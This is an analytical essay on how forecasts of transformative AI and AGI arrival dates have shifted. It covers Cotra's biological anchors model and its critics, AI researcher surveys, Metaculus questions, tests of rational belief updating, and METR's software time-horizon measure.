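| Automating AI research would be enough | Lower bar | Earlier |
| The first transformative models need not learn new skills efficiently, so short horizons are more plausible | Second thought, following from the lower bar | Earlier |
| A separate anchor for language models scaled up to brain size | Second thought | Earlier |
| Investment and research speed up when AI makes money or does some of the research | Second thought | Earlier |
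| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as the model assumed | Corrected parameter | Earlier |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Event | Slightly earlier |
| AI beat forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks | Event | Earlier, by an unclear amount |
| New scaling results implied that a model of a given size needs more data | Event | Later |
| Companies had found few valuable uses for language models | Event | Later |

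Cotra revised her forecast mainly because she lowered the bar for what a model would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning researchers and engineers, because AI that could do this work would soon build the more capable kind. If people alone needed ten more years to create an AI scientist, AI that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. Her definition of transformative AI stayed the same, but she changed her view of which system would bring it about.

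One reader reasonably objected that AI research also involves waiting for computers, and automating the researchers' work does not make experiments run faster. If five of those ten years are spent waiting for computation, making the human part ten times faster still leaves five and a half years, so the revision should be correspondingly smaller.

The new data requirement pushed Cotra's forecast toward a later date, even though it came from a finding that made AI training more efficient. The finding, that smaller models trained on more data make better use of computation, had barely moved Irpan's forecast, and one reader could not see how it could lengthen one. Cotra's model sets the size of the network by comparison with the brain and then estimates how much data a network of that size needs, and the finding raised that estimate. If she had fixed a level of performance instead, the same finding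 would have moved the date earlier.

Readers also questioned the shape of the new curve, which added almost 4 percentage points a year to the probability of transformative AI from 2036 to 2040 but only 1 point a year from then until 2050. Cotra answered that spending was rising quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so for decades, so the yearly probability should fall once growth slowed. One reader agreed about the slowdown but pointed out that nobody knew it would come in 2040, and that averaging over the possible dates would give a smoother curve. That seems right, and the smoother curve would put the probability of transformative AI before 2050 above 60%.

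### Second thoughts and the first forecast

Cotra attributed most of the revision to further thinking and conversations, and less of it to events. Anyone who had thought about the problem for longer could therefore have made most of the ten-year shift in 2020. The 2020 probability distribution was wide, but its width mostly reflected uncertainty about how much computation a transformative AI system would need, and much less the chance that Cotra would soon want a different forecasting model.

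A forecaster can't predict which way she will revise her forecast, but she can guess how large the revision might be. If two years of discussion can shift a median by ten years, someone relying on Cotra's first forecast should have considered both 2040 and 2060 quite plausible as her next median. The revised forecast allows for shifts of this size better than it appears to. The period over which the cumulative probability rises from 10% to 60% narrowed from 32 years to 24, but it ran from 12 to 44 years ahead in 2020 and from 4 to 28 years ahead in 2022, so it became wider in proportion to its distance.

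Forecasts revised through conversation are also open to social influence. Cotra wrote that admitting a large change might make people trust her earlier judgement less, which gave her a reason to revise her forecast too little. In the other direction, most of her social circle expected transformative AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, though most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have called them too early. She did not know how to correct for either influence. She later gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, but for a milestone substantially weaker than transformative AI, so the gap between 2040 and her later 50% date is an upper limit on how much further her view had moved.

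### The growth rate that was wrong

None of the 2022 changes directly corrected Cotra's estimate of the historical rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander argued in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, that this estimate had ruined the forecast. He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the assumptions in Cotra's model, and in a 2023 successor by Davidson, with Epoch AI's measurements. The two forecasters had expected effective computation, the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but they had assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year, and the measured figure was 200%.

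A short calculation shows what such an error does. Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². If effective computation grows by a factor g each year, the number of years needed is

12 / log₁₀(g)

Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending would double every two years and the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, so the amount of computation a project can buy grows 1.87-fold a year. Algorithmic progress of 30% a year raises g to 2.43. The gap then closes in 31 years, in 2051, very near the model's median. If algorithmic progress is instead 200% a year, g rises to 5.6 and the gap closes in 16 years, in 2036, fifteen years earlier.

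| Yearly growth in purchased computation | Algorithms improve 30% a year | Algorithms improve 200% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.87-fold (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 2051 | 2036 |
| 2.8-fold (implied by the expected total of 3.6) | 2042 | 2033 |
| 3.6-fold (Epoch AI's measurement) | 2038 | 2032 |

The table ignores the limits that Cotra placed on each trend, and nobody can increase spending at such rates for decades. It largely supports Alexander's verdict. If the forecasters assumed the 3.6-fold growth that Crox attributes to them, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall. But under Cotra's slower rates after 2025, purchased computation matters almost as much, because correcting it alone moves the forecast from 2051 to 2038.

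Errors in a starting level shift the forecast date much less than errors in a rate. At Cotra's rates, a tenfold mistake in the computation required, or in how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, shifts the date by about two and a half years, and a thousandfold mistake by about eight. This is why the strange anchors, which attracted most of the ridicule, mattered so little. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a review of a draft from April 2020, David Roodman objected mainly to the "ecumenical" way the report mixed the anchors. But Alexander reports that keeping only the human brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the output, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

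Cotra had taken the 30% largely from one paper. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had retrained a series of image classifiers and found that by 2019, matching AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation. The computation required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a transformative model, since none existed. In the calculation above, the paper's own rate gives 2044, so her adjustment explains about seven of the fifteen years and the paper's rate explains the rest. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

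People noticed the problem early. A reader of the 2022 revision asked whether Cotra still assumed a halving time of about 2.5 years, even though newer data pointed to one year. On the same calculation, a one-year halving time gives 2041. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research also predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had.

Davidson's model, which includes AI speeding up its own development, originally gave a median of 2043. When Crox put in the measured growth rates, the median became 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but that is weak confirmation because many of the people who hold that opinion have followed the same trends. Measurements have shown that the original growth rates were wrong, but the twelve orders of magnitude are still a guess.

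### Whether the method was sound

Yudkowsky had rejected the approach long before the post-mortem. He thought the brain's computation placed no useful limit on what a machine would need. He also expected researchers to find a new kind of method, which no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent, and argued that if existing methods would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better one first. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that no such break had occurred by early 2026, and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable, as Cotra had expected. He still credits Yudkowsky with being right that Cotra's dates were too late. AI could arrive before the 2050s through fast progress with the old methods or through the invention of new ones, and fast progress alone was enough to make her dates too late.

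Whether Cotra's dates were too late, and by how much, depends on the milestone. Matthew Barnett pointed out in a reply to Yudkowsky that her definition of transformative AI requires a world economy that could double within about four years. Barnett's own median for that was around 2045, and he considered 2050 still reasonable. Even if AGI now looks likely by the early 2030s, that refutes her model only if explosive growth follows AGI almost at once.

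The model's flexibility is a more serious problem. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Kokotajlo recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he believed and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same model could give 2030 or 2050, people did not admit that they started with an intuition and chose the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that working with the spreadsheet had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe. A reader of the post-mortem similarly suspected that social pressure had kept the original forecast's date respectable, and that other inputs would have shifted if the estimate of algorithmic progress had been right. Alexander thought this unlikely because Cotra had almost no other studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. The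 reader replied that in her 2022 revision, Cotra had found several other reasonable ways to shorten the forecast.

Changing the inputs to Cotra's model can change its output a lot, even when nobody is motivated to change them. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* applies the model to superforecasters' estimates of inputs such as hardware prices and spending, taken from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. This produced about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas the median superforecaster, when asked directly, had said 3.75%. Either the superforecasters had strong reasons for doubt that the model leaves out, or they had not noticed what their own estimates implied.

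### What Open Philanthropy did with it

The forecast mattered because Open Philanthropy had commissioned it. Alexander, reviewing the report in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), estimated that the foundation had $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety. When Cotra released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked people not to spread its main charts, because the conclusions were not yet the foundation's "institutional view" and might contain errors. But in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, later called it the most informative forecast he knew, while warning that its many assumptions counted against it.

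In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky charged that the foundation and the effective altruists around it (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) had relied on poorly founded forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, let those forecasts govern funding, and promoted them over better views. He recalled the foundation's staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented its outlook and that his own institute should expect funding decisions to follow from it. He asked for evidence that anyone who expected transformative AI sooner had controlled substantial sums before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He did not count concessions such as a 10% chance by 2036, which he compared to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship conceding a 10% chance that it will go down within the week.

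Several people who had worked at or near Open Philanthropy replied. One agreed that a median of about thirty years fairly summarised what the organisation believed in 2020, but said that it had made little difference to technical grants, because staff chose projects for the case where AI came early, in which they thought their money would do the most good. The person who had overseen the organisation's AI-risk work from 2016 to 2022 described spending considerable time on what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained, and added that a trader can make good decisions without a precise forecast of the share price. An engineer who had worked on Davidson's later model, which gave earlier dates, said that its basic argument had existed in a spreadsheet since December 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

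These are recollections by people defending their own record, but one piece of evidence predates the dispute. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of advanced AI within twenty years, and that without this belief the foundation would have made the subject a lower priority. This contradicts the stronger charge that the foundation based its funding on a thirty-year median. It doesn't rebut the complaint that the published median shaped what everyone else thought respectable.

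Part of the charge concerned effective altruists at Oxford, and Toby Ord had data on some of their forecasts. In 2017 he had asked staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI's arrival without seeing each other's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, was sixteen years earlier than the 2050 date Cotra published in 2020. Some people close to the foundation clearly expected AGI much sooner than the date in its best-known report.

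Owen Cotton-Barratt, another respondent, had disagreed with parts of the report at the time but still valued it for laying out its reasoning so that others could dispute it. Yudkowsky replied that earnest people can still end up believing what suits their funders and friends, and on LessWrong he told another critic that it would have been better to say "I don't know". That answer would have avoided a false date, but it would also have left nothing to correct. Cotra wrote down a rate of algorithmic progress, named the study it came from and admitted that she had spent "the least time" on it, so readers were able to challenge the number within two years and Crox could later replace it with a measurement.

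Hobbhahn's other criticism suggests how Cotra might have caught it sooner. The model used a single halving time for algorithms for each anchor, although nobody knew the value well. Entering the three rates discussed above, 30%, 68% and 200% a year, into the twelve-orders calculation gives 2051, 2044 and 2036. Cotra could have seen from this fifteen-year spread in 2020 that the halving time was the input to research next.

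## How surveys and public forecasts moved after ChatGPT

Forecasts from thousands of people depend less on any one social circle than Cotra's did. Two large groups were already giving dates for human-level AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. One was AI researchers, whom AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed four times. The other was users of Metaculus, a public website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later.

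### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. In October 2023 it widened the list to five conferences and a journal. It received 2,778 responses, about four times as many as in 2022, from 15% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results.

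The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task, will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

The pooled median forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 fourteen months later. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summed up their view of advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". However, they did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054, as Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The survey results took a long time to appear. In early 2026 *Artificial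 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, still gave 2047 as the latest median from a large survey.

### From three answers to one curve

Half of the respondents, chosen at random, gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. The survey's "median" is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%.

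In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers exactly, and some of the fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that match all three answers exactly, the pooled result hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

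The method of pooling matters more. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 1%, and by 2100 at 100%, 90% and 10%. The mean is 37% by 2040 and 67% by 2100, while the median is 20% and 90%. The mean gives more weight than the median to the few who expect HLMI very soon at early dates, and to the few who think it may take centuries at later dates. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted. He preferred the median, mainly because it gives the same curve whether the analyst pools probabilities or years, but he had very low confidence that using it was an improvement.

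The format of the question also affects the forecast. Respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely typically said 20. Those asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years typically said 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40. After fitting and averaging, the forecasts reached a 50% chance at 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

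The gap is much larger when the question is about jobs. Some respondents forecast when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The pooled median was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 date is 69 years later than that year's date for HLMI. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that do every task better should be able to do every job.

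Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues undisrupted. The question about labor follows others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make people more cautious. Some may also have answered as if employers had to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The RAND review makes this last explanation more believable because it describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the question excludes.

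Adamczewski therefore treated the two questions as versions of the same question and gave them equal weight. With median pooling, the combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He also checked how other authors had used the survey. Of 20 articles that cited it, seven gave a date for at least one milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Quoting only the HLMI date of 2047 as the experts' forecast leaves out the survey's 2116 date for labor and the combined date of 2073.

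### How much the researchers changed their minds

The pooled curve is quite flat around its median, so a small change in probability was enough to move the median date by thirteen years. Under the original method, the 2023 curve reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% only in 2110. A straight line between those points gives a 56% chance of HLMI by 2060, but the real curve probably rises faster at first, so the figure may have been nearer 60%. The 2022 figure was 50%, so the odds of HLMI by 2060 rose from 1 to somewhere between 1.3 and 1.5.

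The early part of the curve implies a similar update. In 2022 the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029. In 2023 they gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2031. Interpolating gives about 15% by 2029, which raises the odds by a factor of 1.6. The 10% date moved two years earlier and the median moved thirteen years earlier, but both shifts fit evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. That is a modest revision for a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. By comparison, Irpan's odds for AGI by 2035 tripled between 2020 and 2024.

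Forecasts for narrower tasks also changed little. Both surveys asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could pass for a hit artist's. The forecast dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year.

The change seems real. Even in the question format that gives later dates, the median wait for HLMI was 34 years, shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. Adding four venues did not notably change the opinions reported. Participation bias remains possible with a 15% response rate, though Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

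The pooled curve also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. On Adamczewski's combined version of the question, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of automation by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. They may not have known how far apart they were. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot".

### The Metaculus questions

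Matthew Barnett, who later defended Cotra's dates against Yudkowsky, wrote the harder of Metaculus's two long-running questions about AGI. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asks for the date on which someone publicly announces a system that passes a set of tests. It must be a single unified system, not a collection of separate programs. It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges, who can send text, images and audio, try to expose it as a machine. It must also pass a robotics test and score highly on the benchmarks MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and APPS (programming problems).

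| When Metaculus users gave the forecast | Median date for general AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 | about 17 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6½ |
| November 2026 | April 2030 | 3½ |

The range was wide throughout. In February 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038. By October 2025, the median had shifted later by more than three years. Copies of the forecast stored by Longterm Wiki, a reference site, show that the median had begun to move earlier again by February 2026 and had moved further by March. In November 2026 the median was again April 2030, as in February 2025, but that date was now three and a half years away instead of five.

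Anthony (2020) set an easier target in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The median Metaculus forecast moved from around 2051 in early 2020 to 2028 by the end of October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The surveyed researchers' median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. The two groups were answering different questions, but Metaculus users seem to have reacted to the language models of 2020 to 2022, while the researchers largely did not.

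During 2023, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI reached January 2026, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported. It then moved later, to December 2026 as of December 2024, April 2027 as of September 2025 and October 2027 as of October 2025. The median was about two years away in both December 2024 and October 2025, so much of this shift is what one should expect when time passes and no such system arrives.

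### Expecting to be more worried later

Forecast AGI dates mostly moved earlier in the five years to early 2025. One commenter fitted a line to the Metaculus medians from 2022 onward, found that they were falling by 16 years per year, and extrapolated to AGI on 31 October 2023. The commenter added that the same data could equally reflect one steep drop in early 2022 and little change afterwards.

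A better argument starts from the forecaster's own expectations. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses people who become much more worried about an AI catastrophe each time they try an impressive new model. Their reaction may be reasonable if they did not expect the model to be so good, but many of them did. Carlsmith argues that anyone who expects to be more worried, on average, after seeing the next model should be more worried now.

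In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if they saw such a model and at 10% otherwise. Their probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% because the danger does not yet feel real, they are ignoring their own prediction. Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these imply that he would be about 92% sure things would be fine when he saw such an AI, but he did not expect to feel that confident.

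A researcher who forecasts that transformative AI will arrive in 2060, but expects to say 2045 after the next two generations of models, should move the forecast earlier now.

The direction of a revision can still be predictable, as long as a small chance of a large drop balances the likely rise. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill. The risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall, so there is an 80% chance that no sign appears and the risk rises to 10%, and a 20% chance that the sign appears and the risk falls to zero.

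A forecaster can raise their probability of AGI several years in a row without having made a mistake. Suppose they give AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and think that each year there is a 15% chance of progress stalling, which would reduce the probability of AGI by 2030 to zero. Each year without a stall divides that probability by 0.85, so over five such years it rises from 20% to 24%, 28%, 33%, 38% and then 45%. These five upward revisions would look like a habit of underestimating AI, but the chance of such a run was 44% from the start.

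A rational forecaster can give at most a 1/x chance that their own probability will later be x times as high. For example, someone who thinks an event is 10% likely should give at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 20%.

This limit makes the Metaculus shift look less like a forecasting failure. In October 2022, its users gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. In February 2025, they gave it a 75% chance of arriving by April 2038, and so a slightly higher chance by 2040. The median had moved by about ten years, but the probability of arrival by 2040 had risen by a factor of only about 1.5. In October 2022, a rational forecaster could have given almost a two-thirds chance of a rise that large.

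### Testing a series of revisions

A reader of Carlsmith's essay applied the limit to a forecaster who keeps swinging between 20% and 30%. Each rise can have at most a 2/3 chance and each fall at most 7/8, so the chance of ten complete swings, each a rise and a fall, is no more than about half a percent. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this idea into a general test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, comparing the movement in a forecaster's probability to the reduction in their uncertainty.

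They measure movement by adding up the squares of the revisions, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecaster starts at p₀ and ends at p_T, then a rational forecaster's revisions satisfy

E[Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)]

where E means the average over everything that might have happened. For one revision from p to q, the squared revision minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). By the conservation of expected evidence, the average of q is p, so this difference averages zero.

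Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the rule. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is therefore 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

For AGI, take an invented forecaster who revises the probability of "AGI by 2030" once a year.

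| Year | Probability | Squared revision | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% | | 0.0900 |
| 2021 | 15% | 0.0025 | 0.1275 |
| 2022 | 25% | 0.0100 | 0.1875 |
| 2023 | 35% | 0.0100 | 0.2275 |
| 2024 | 30% | 0.0025 | 0.2100 |
| 2025 | 45% | 0.0225 | 0.2475 |

The squared revisions add up to a movement of 0.0475, while uncertainty rose by 0.1575. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is therefore 0.0475 + 0.1575 = 0.205, a difference that averages zero for a rational forecaster. If the forecaster makes no more revisions until the answer is known, the final jump will add 0.3025 if AGI arrives by 2030 and 0.2025 if it does not. Total movement will then be 0.35 or 0.25, compared with an expected 0.09.

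This is only weak evidence against the forecaster. Movement can't be negative, so it can reach four times its average in at most a quarter of cases. By the same reasoning, a total of at least 0.35 could occur up to about 26% of the time, and a total of at least 0.25 up to about 36% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin derive a stricter limit, but for someone who starts at 10%, total movement still has to exceed 1.64 before that limit puts its probability below 5%. Each ten-point revision adds only 0.01, so a forecaster who moves in such steps would need more than a hundred revisions to reach that total.

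### Why the AGI forecasts do not settle it

Most published AGI forecasts are dates, but the test requires the probability of a fixed claim. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values cannot fail any such test on its own, because a rational person would probably produce that series in some situation. Medians have a similar problem. Converting them to probabilities doesn't help much if there has been only one revision. The old median is by definition the year by which the forecast gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and at p = 50% the term (2p − 1) is zero, so a revision of any size passes the test.

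The test also detects only one kind of error, which is in effect a tendency to drift back towards 50%. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. For detecting a drift towards one particular answer, such as "AGI is near", Augenblick and Rabin say that quite different tests would work better. The obvious one checks whether the average revision across many separate questions is zero.

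But the AGI forecasts do not provide many separate questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test on data with total movement below 3. Reaching 3 would take about sixty independent series like the invented one. The researchers, the Metaculus users and the people who build forecasting models all watched the same few companies release the same AI models. If all of them moved their forecasts earlier in 2023, that is closer to one observation than to hundreds. Their methods differ, but the news behind the forecasts was largely the same, and people who use one method read the results of the others. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods.

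Forecasts can also move because different people are answering. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, and in 2023 respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. The general AI question on Metaculus grew from about 1,500 forecasters in February 2025 to about 1,900 in November 2026. If a crowd that gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance is joined by an equal number of newcomers who give it 50%, the average rises to 30% even if nobody changes their mind.

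Finally, a revision may reflect expectations about the tests more than expectations about AGI. The date for general AI depends on whichever requirement is met last, which could be the robotics test or the two-hour Turing test. Somebody has to stage both, so the date could fall after AGI arrives. It could also fall too early. An analysis of the AGI questions, which Longterm Wiki summarises, warns that a system could pass the tests and still be unable to act independently enough to replace human workers.

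Resolved questions are a better guide to whether forecasters usually underestimate progress. An early analysis of Metaculus' questions about AI found weak evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred, and called this inconclusive. In 2022, language models scored much higher on MMLU and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, than forecasters had predicted. One participant in an online discussion argued that forecasters should now expect human-level AI sooner, since the surprises had all been in the same direction. Another replied that these two benchmarks were more relevant than the average Metaculus question but could not strongly outweigh the site's record.

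That was a reasonable answer given the evidence at the time, but Todd later found that over the 18 months to October 2026 almost every group, including the experts and superforecasters on the LEAP forecasting panel, had expected slower progress than occurred. This is a reason to suspect that current forecasts are too late, but forecasters did not have it in 2022. Even in early 2025, a forecaster who moved dates earlier just because they had been getting earlier would have seen Metaculus move later over the next eight months.

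## Coding agents and the reversals of 2025 and early 2026

Metaculus users and many professional AI forecasters moved their dates for general AI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Most of these forecasters were watching how well AI could write software, because coding is a large part of AI research, and AI that does that research might speed up its own development. Coding also has a measure that forecasters can extrapolate, the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in March 2025.

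### From reasoning models to GPT-5

Forecast dates first moved earlier after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and demonstrated its successor, o3, that December. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that o3's test scores were well above what people had expected. OpenAI had trained these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that follows AI, many people hoped that the skill would carry over to work that is hard to check. They had a precedent, because training models to follow instructions had improved them at almost everything users asked for.

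In 2025, AI models were much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this gap had more or less ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

Computing power was another worry. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from letting models think for longer, which uses more computing power every time someone asks a question. Toby Ord also estimated that a model might learn one-millionth as much per unit of computing power from this kind of reinforcement learning as from predicting the next word. By the end of the year, many forecasters expected slower progress.

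In July 2026, Wiblin (2026) largely withdrew the argument about thinking time in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, because an analysis of METR's data had found that successful AI work kept costing about 3% of what a person would charge. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks. The argument that progress did not carry over to messier work has held up better. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where an AI manager hires the baristas and deals with the Swedish authorities. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

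### How METR measures a time horizon

In Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person one second and the longest 30 hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script took three seconds. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful ones took. It then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

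P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives h and β for each model. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The odds of success are (h/t)^β. Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is exactly five, β is about 0.86, and the model should succeed at 88% of tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon and 12% of tasks ten times as long.

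GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and by early 2025 o3 had reached 110 minutes. The horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days over this period (95% interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trusted this growth rate more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift all the models' horizons together. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later supported them. Allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

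METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take professionals who are new to them, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do whatever an employee does in two hours. Nor does it mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third, so an employer can't fix those failures by running the model again.

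The tasks are also cleaner than most work, since a program must be able to score them. Models did worse on the messier ones, though they improved on those at a similar rate. The horizon can be far shorter in other domains. In a January 2026 note for METR on the measure's limits, one of the study's main authors put it 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen.

METR's task set has included few tasks of the lengths forecasters most needed. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range the leading models were passing through in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to, and raise its score. In January 2026 METR released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them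 under timed conditions. METR estimated how long the other 26 would take a person.

### Greenblatt's revision of August 2025

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt moved his forecast later even though progress had sped up, relying heavily on this measure. Very fast progress would have meant an eight-hour horizon, nearly perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software problems), and 75–80% on Cybench (a set of hacking exercises). GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Reaching eight hours would have taken another 1.8 doublings, or eight months at the pace of 2025.

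In the post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave probabilities for the date by which AI could fully automate AI research.

| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | New divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

The last column shows how likely the evidence would be if automation arrived in each period, relative to the other periods. The likelihood is highest for the middle period, which fits Greenblatt's reasoning. One would expect steady progress without a jump if automation comes in the early 2030s.

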